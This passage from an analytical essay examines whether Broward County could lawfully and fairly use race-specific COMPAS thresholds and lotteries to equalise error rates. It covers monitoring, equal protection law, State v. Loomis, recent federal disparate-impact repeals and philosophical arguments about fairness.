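If the groups differ and the shares of wrong labels in the two groups add up to less than 100 percent, the groups look more alike than they are, so the rule corrects too little. In Broward, if 10 percent of each group had the wrong label at random, the label-only rule would leave an equalised odds gap of about 4 points instead of zero, which is still far below 21.4.

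The second condition is easy to meet, since even random guessing just satisfies it. The first is more fragile, and Awasthi and colleagues prove that a moderate breach of it can leave a rule less fair than the one it replaced. They also fitted the method to COMPAS scores for half of the defendants and tested it on the other half. The results followed the theory when they changed labels at random, but the first condition failed when they changed labels only for people the original rule had misclassified. On a separate census dataset, even a moderate level of the same kind of error widened the gap sharply.

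To check for this, a county could ask a sample of defendants how they describe their own race and compare the answers with its records. It should worry if mistakes in the records are more common among flagged people than among others of the same race and outcome. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes in which the county applies the other group's rule to a person. In Broward, a 10 percent rate of such mistakes alone would also leave a gap of nearly 4 points.

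### Later years, other places and judges

A rule can pass all of these checks and still go out of date. A change in the base rate is not necessarily a problem, because equalised odds compares the groups' reoffenders with each other and their non-reoffenders with each other. Barenstein's correction lowered both groups' base rates by about 9 points without changing the FPRs or moving either TPR by much more than a point. Reoffending was also fairly steady over the period ProPublica studied. The rate was 38.4 percent among people assessed in the first quarter of 2013 and about 35 percent in each of the next four quarters.

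The thresholds fail when the scores of reoffenders or non-reoffenders change in one group more than in the other. This could happen if the county began assessing different kinds of defendants, or if police changed whom they arrest.

A change in the score can be harder to spot. COMPAS deciles depend on the county's norm group. Suppose a new norm group lowered everyone's score by one decile. Cuts at 6 and 4 would then flag the people who used to score at least 7 and 5. The gap would be only 1.4 points, so checking the gap alone would not reveal a problem. But the rule would miss nearly half of reoffenders instead of 37 percent. A county should monitor the error rates as well as the difference between them.

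Using the thresholds in another county is riskier. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues found that arrest rates for violent crime vary widely from place to place, so the same conduct could produce different measured error rates. Each county would need to fit the rule to its own records, and a small county might not have enough.

Results also arrive late. A county that introduced the rule in January and wanted to check it on a full year's defendants would have to wait three years for the last of them to complete the two-year follow-up. Shorter follow-ups would give an earlier warning, but they measure a different outcome from the one used to fit the thresholds.

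The rule may also affect the outcomes used to check it. If a flag leads a judge to keep someone in jail, that person has less opportunity to be rearrested. ProPublica partly corrected for this by leaving out time spent in custody. But Barenstein cites work by Cowgill suggesting that longer detention before trial itself affects whether people reoffend, so flags that lengthen detention could still change the reoffending rates the county measures.

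Judges can reopen the gap even if the flags remain balanced, for instance by giving less weight to white defendants' flags. Suppose both groups have an FPR of 34 percent and a TPR of 63 percent, and judges detain 60 percent of flagged black defendants, 50 percent of flagged white defendants and 10 percent of unflagged defendants in each group. If their decisions depend only on the flag and race, they detain 27 percent of black non-reoffenders and 24 percent of white ones. Among reoffenders, the figures are about 42 and 35 percent.

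It is unclear how closely Broward judges follow the score. One judge told ProPublica that he had not relied on it for years, but Barenstein reports that Cowgill found a noticeable effect at the boundaries between score categories. A county can check for unequal treatment without waiting two years by comparing how often judges detain flagged and unflagged people of each race. If those rates differ by race, equal error rates in the flags will not mean equal error rates in detention.

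### What a sound report would contain

A county that adopted the rule should publish enough for outsiders to repeat these checks:

- the number of people in each group with each score and outcome, which lets anyone recalculate the error rates or choose other thresholds
- the dates, exclusions and matching method behind the sample, with the offences that count as reoffending
- both error rates for each group, measured on defendants who played no part in setting the thresholds, with margins of error
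- the amount of uncaught reoffending that would reopen the gap to a size the county considers unacceptable
- the results of a check on recorded race
- the COMPAS version and norm group in use, the date of the next review, and the gap that would lead the county to fit the thresholds again
- judges' decisions for flagged and unflagged people in each group.

The county should set the acceptable gap before it sees the results. With a sample like Broward's, the measured gap would exceed a limit of 1 percentage point in most years by chance alone, while a limit of 10 points would allow almost half the gap that ProPublica found.

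## Whether a court could use such a rule

A county that kept the gap closed would still have to defend the rule to judges and to the people it labels, because the rule treats defendants differently by race and decides some cases by chance. The county could drop the lottery and keep the separate thresholds, since fixed thresholds of 6 and 4 leave a gap of only 1.2 points in Broward. It could not keep the lottery and drop the separate thresholds, because a lottery that treats both races alike closes the gap only by ignoring the score.

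| Score | Common cut at 5, either race | Adjusted rule, black defendant | Adjusted rule, white defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### Separate cuts and the equal protection clause

The equal protection clause of the US Constitution binds every state and county. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article on facts that stand in for race, gives the general rule that government may not expressly make certain benefits and burdens depend on race. COMPAS with one threshold for everyone does not do this, because race is not an input. The adjusted rule sets thresholds by race, so it would have to survive strict scrutiny. Under this test, as the Department of Justice (2025) describes it in a rule on civil rights enforcement, the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive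 means of achieving it.

The Supreme Court applied the test in 2023, when it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023), the Court found that courts could not measure the universities' aims, such as training future leaders, and that the universities had not tied their use of race closely enough to those aims. A lawful programme must also not use race as a stereotype or a negative, and must eventually end.

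A county would do better than the universities on measurement, since it could state the gap before and after the change to a tenth of a point. The other conditions look much harder to meet. For a white defendant who scores 4, race is plainly a negative. The rule also has no natural end, because the county would need it for as long as the two groups' scores were distributed differently. The Court gave the safety of prisoners as an example of a compelling interest, which can justify separating them by race for a time. Closing an error-rate gap does not protect anyone's safety in that way, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimate that it reduces safety.

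The Broward figures make the least restrictive means requirement especially hard to meet. A single cut at 6 would give every black defendant the same label as the adjusted rule does, without using race. The separate white cut only adds flags on white defendants who score 4 or 5. Those flags catch some reoffenders, but a county could protect black defendants from wrongful flags without them. To justify separate cuts, it would have to argue that equality between the groups is itself a compelling interest. The Department of Justice calls the use of race to remove unequal outcomes "racial balancing" and regards it as exactly what the clause forbids.

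Some legal scholars think the law leaves more room for using race. Yang and Dobbie, in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, separate the direct effects of race, which arise when race is an input, from proxy effects, which arise when other inputs are correlated with it. All commonly used prediction tools leave race out, in line with the mainstream legal view, but *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* disputes that using race always violates the Equal Protection Clause. Removing race and everything correlated with it is unlikely to work, because almost every input is correlated with race. *Race-Aware Algorithms* makes the related argument that a court should first ask whether a particular use of race is discrimination, and only if it is should the designer face the heavy burden of justification that applies to affirmative action.

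These arguments help defend some steps a county might take that don't make a defendant's label depend on his own race, such as recording race to measure error rates, or comparing several scores and adopting the one with the smallest gap. Separate thresholds are about the hardest form of race-aware design to defend because they use the defendant's race at the moment of decision. A federal court would probably strike them down.

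### What *State v. Loomis* decided

The best-known ruling on COMPAS, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), dealt with sex rather than race. Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and to driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The trial judge mentioned this when refusing probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

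Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure. He said that the secret formula prevented him from checking the score's accuracy, that the score judged him by group data, and that it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. It found that Loomis could see his scores, check the 21 listed answers about his record, and argue that other facts made the scores wrong. It accepted the group data because the score was only one factor among several.

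The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. The state said that the software scored men and women the same way and then compared each person with a norm group of the same sex. The court did not need to settle this. It reasoned that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women, so including sex made the scores more accurate and served both defendants and the justice system.

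Loomis had pointed out that accuracy does not always make a generalisation lawful. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, despite the state's statistics on young men and drinking. But that was an equal protection case, and Loomis brought no such claim, so the Wisconsin court ruled only on due process.

A decision that approved of sex-specific scoring because it improved accuracy gives little support to race-specific thresholds. In Broward, setting a separate threshold for each sex could make the labels more accurate, but setting thresholds by race makes them slightly less accurate.

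The court also barred judges from using a COMPAS risk score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision, and the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including one that some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk. The court cited ProPublica's findings on this point and noted that Northpointe disputed them, but it did not change the risk labels.

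The ruling covers only sentencing in Wisconsin, so it would not bind a Florida judge at a bail hearing. It is also a rather weak endorsement of COMPAS, because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he had given it little or no weight.

### Federal policy on unequal effects

Until recently, federal rules gave a county some reason to worry about a gap in error rates. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it affects one group more harshly, even if nobody intended that. Department of Justice regulations applied the doctrine to organisations the department funded, barring methods that had the effect of racial discrimination. A separate provision allowed these organisations, and sometimes required them, to consider race to overcome such effects. Private plaintiffs could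 not enforce the regulations after a Supreme Court ruling in 2001, but the department still could.

The department repealed both provisions on 10 December 2025, after an executive order issued that April called for an end to disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A similar repeal by the Transportation Department took effect on 11 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), and *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (ABC News, 2026) reported one by the Education Department in July.

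The change has reached employment too. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* announced a legal opinion in June 2026 against the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has submitted for White House review a proposal to withdraw them. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend the employment statute, and that people can still bring private and state-law claims.

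A county that uses COMPAS with a single threshold and unequal error rates now faces little risk of action by these federal departments, while separate thresholds by race would invite it. The county can also no longer argue that federal regulations encourage it to adjust for race. A state could keep its own disparate-impact rules, but they cannot override the equal protection clause.

### Two defendants with the same risk

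A rule can be unlawful and still be fair. Suppose a black man and a white man have the same criminal record, a COMPAS score of 5, and a risk of reoffending just under one half. A shared threshold of 5 flags both men, but the adjusted rule flags only the white man.

The philosopher Robert Long has defended scores with unequal error rates. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, sets out Long's argument step by step:

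1. A higher FPR in one group does not give its members a reason to wish they belonged to the other group.
2. If an inequality gives a group's members no such reason, they have no complaint of procedural unfairness based on it.
3. If no member has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to them.
4. An unequal FPR is therefore not enough to make a procedure unfair.

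The first premise is disputed. The black man might complain that he ran almost twice the risk of a wrongful flag. Long would answer that this confuses a group's average with the man's own risk. If he had been white with the same record, COMPAS would have given him the same score and the same flag.

Under the adjusted rule, the white man has a reason to wish he belonged to the other group, because he would then not be flagged. The black man could not make this complaint under the common cut. Long's argument therefore defends the common cut but does not answer the white man's objection to the adjusted rule.

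Brian Hedden, another philosopher whom Lippert-Rasmussen quotes, holds that fairness requires only one of the usual statistical tests, calibration. This view by itself does not count against the adjusted rule, which does not change the deciles or what they mean. To object to the separate thresholds, someone who shares Hedden's view also needs the principle that people with equal risks should get equal decisions.

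People who think unequal error rates are unfair can reject Long's first premise, which imagines changing a man's race while keeping his record the same. If police stop black men more often, or if segregation and poor schools made his arrest more likely, he would probably have had a shorter record and a lower score had he lived as a white man, so he has good reason to prefer that life. This is a strong argument that the state owes him something, but a weaker one for the adjusted rule, which spares every black man who scores 5, whatever his history, and flags a white man with the same record who may have grown up just as poor.

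There is also a direct argument for equal error rates. People who will not reoffend are all equally innocent of the predicted crime, and any of them would be harmed by a wrongful flag. The state should therefore not wrongly flag innocent people in one group more often than in another.

Whether the rule treats the two men equally depends on whether we compare their chances of being flagged before or after we know their scores. Suppose neither will reoffend. Before the scores are known, the adjusted rule gives both men the same chance of a flag, while the common cut gives the black man a much higher one. Once we know that both scored 5, the adjusted rule is certain to flag one and spare the other. Supporters of equal error rates compare the men before the scores are known, and Long compares them afterwards. Long's comparison seems more relevant in a courtroom, because a judge has the score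 and cannot know who will reoffend. The earlier comparison matters more to a legislature choosing a policy for everyone who will come before the courts.

Lippert-Rasmussen asks whether it is unfair for a label to mean different things in different groups. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee judges everyone by the same standard and, among both men and women, correctly classifies 90 percent of qualified applicants and 90 percent of unqualified ones.

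| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Share of those judged qualified who are | 84% | 27% |

The error rates are equal, but "qualified" means something very different for men and women. Few people would say the committee is biased against men. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that if this is fair in hiring, it should be fair in sentencing, unless someone can name a relevant difference. He considers several, such as the use of software, the state's involvement, and that punishment harms people while a job benefits them, but finds none convincing. He concludes that fairness does not require a label to mean the same thing in every group when the difference only reflects base rates. Courts should therefore be open, in principle, to corrections that equalise error rates.

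The example supports the first part of this conclusion better than the second. The committee achieves equal error rates without treating men and women differently, but COMPAS cannot achieve them in Broward without treating black and white defendants differently. As evidence that the committee is fair, Lippert-Rasmussen says it would pass an audit study, in which researchers change only the name on an application and see whether the result changes. COMPAS with a common cut also passes this test, because it does not use race, but the adjusted rule fails it for anyone who scores 5. The adjusted rule more closely resembles another committee Lippert-Rasmussen describes, which gives every man five extra points and which he thinks is unfairly biased in men's favour.

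He does not recommend that judges adopt the correction. He leaves open whether concerns such as preventing crime and maintaining political legitimacy outweigh the gain in fairness.

The stricter pair of cutoffs, 7 for black defendants and 5 for white defendants, would weaken the white man's complaint. He could still ask why the county did not spare him too, but the county would not have flagged anyone new to balance the error rates. However, the rule would miss about 390 more black defendants who go on to reoffend. If a county could accept that, its policy would be easier to defend morally, but it would face the same legal test.

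### A flag decided by a random draw

Suppose the white man had scored 4. An honest explanation of his label would be that the rule flags no black defendants with his score but 92 percent of white defendants with it, and that a random draw had put him among the 92 percent.

In Loomis, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin applied standards that would be hard for a lottery to meet, though the case did not involve one. A defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, which includes a chance to check it and respond to it. This man could check his answers and his score, and the county could publish the probability and record the draw, which would make the lottery more open than the COMPAS formula. But he would have nothing to respond to, because the draw contains no information about him. White defendants who score 4 are equally risky on average whether or not the draw flags them.

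A judge would also have trouble using such a rule, because Wisconsin judges must explain the reasoning behind a sentence and may not rely on clearly irrelevant factors. A judge who knows that a random draw produced a flag ought to disregard it, which would cancel its effect. When a judge makes the final decision, the lottery can therefore change outcomes only if the judge does not know which flags it produced, and so believes those defendants are riskier than their scores suggest. A defendant flagged by the draw has good reason to want the judge to know.

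Appeals would have to be limited to mistakes in the score or in how the county ran the draw. If COMPAS had counted an arrest that was not the defendant's, a corrected score of 3 would remove the flag. But a defendant could not show that a properly run draw came out wrong. The county could not offer a fresh draw instead. If every flagged white defendant with a score of 4 asked for one, the share who kept their flag would fall from 92 to 85 percent. The gap would return to about 1 point, almost as large as without a lottery.

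Lotteries have a good justification in some cases. When a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it, one of them has to go without. A coin toss gives both the same chance, leaves no room for favouritism, and saves the hospital from inventing a reason to prefer one. Governments have also distributed burdens by lottery, as the United States did when it drew birth dates to draft men for the Vietnam War. Chance already affects criminal cases, since a defendant's treatment may depend on which judge hears the case.

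Detention is different because the county does not usually have to jail a fixed number of people. The hospital cannot save both patients, and the army had places to fill, but a county could release both of two men who scored 4. Each man also starts with a right to his freedom, which the state needs a reason to take away, while neither patient starts with a right to the kidney. A score of 4 is a good enough reason to hold both men or neither, and the draw does not add a reason. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that we could describe avoiding a long prison term as a benefit, like getting a job. That may be fair when comparing what labels mean, but it leaves out whether people start with a right to what is at stake.

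The two cases would be more alike if the jail were full, because a sheriff with too few beds might reasonably draw lots among people with the same score. But the adjusted rule enters only white defendants in the draw, and its 92 percent comes from matching error rates, not from the number of beds.

The argument from equal claims also rules out lotteries between people whose risks clearly differ. The decile rule meets this condition within each race because everyone in a draw has the same score, but the label-only rule violates it by mixing people with very different scores. A county with the decile scores could use score cutoffs without a lottery, so it would have little reason to defend any lottery.

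### Supervision and support services

The objections to chance are weaker when a flag leads to something milder than jail. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin allows judges to consider COMPAS when setting the conditions of probation, such as how often a person reports to an agent, drug testing, electronic monitoring and treatment. An agent can relax most of these later, but nobody can undo a month in jail. The conditions are still burdens, and someone who breaks one may end up in custody. Extra attention can also do harm. The court cites the American Bar Association's concern that low-risk offenders may become more likely to reoffend when placed with higher-risk ones.

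A lottery is easiest to justify for support services. Suppose a county has 100 places in a voluntary housing or drug treatment programme and 150 people who would benefit about equally. It has to turn some of them away, but it can truthfully tell them that the places ran out, and nobody loses any freedom. A draw would also let the county test whether the programme works by comparing the people who got a place with similar people who did not.

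Race-specific thresholds would not become easier to defend if a flag brought an offer of help, because equal protection law covers benefits as well as burdens. They might also fail to help the people that critics of COMPAS want to protect, since the adjusted rule would withdraw the offer from black defendants who scored 5 and extend it to most white defendants who scored 4. The county would do better to ignore the flag and use the part of COMPAS that measures needs, since a person's risk of rearrest is a poor guide to whether he needs housing or treatment.
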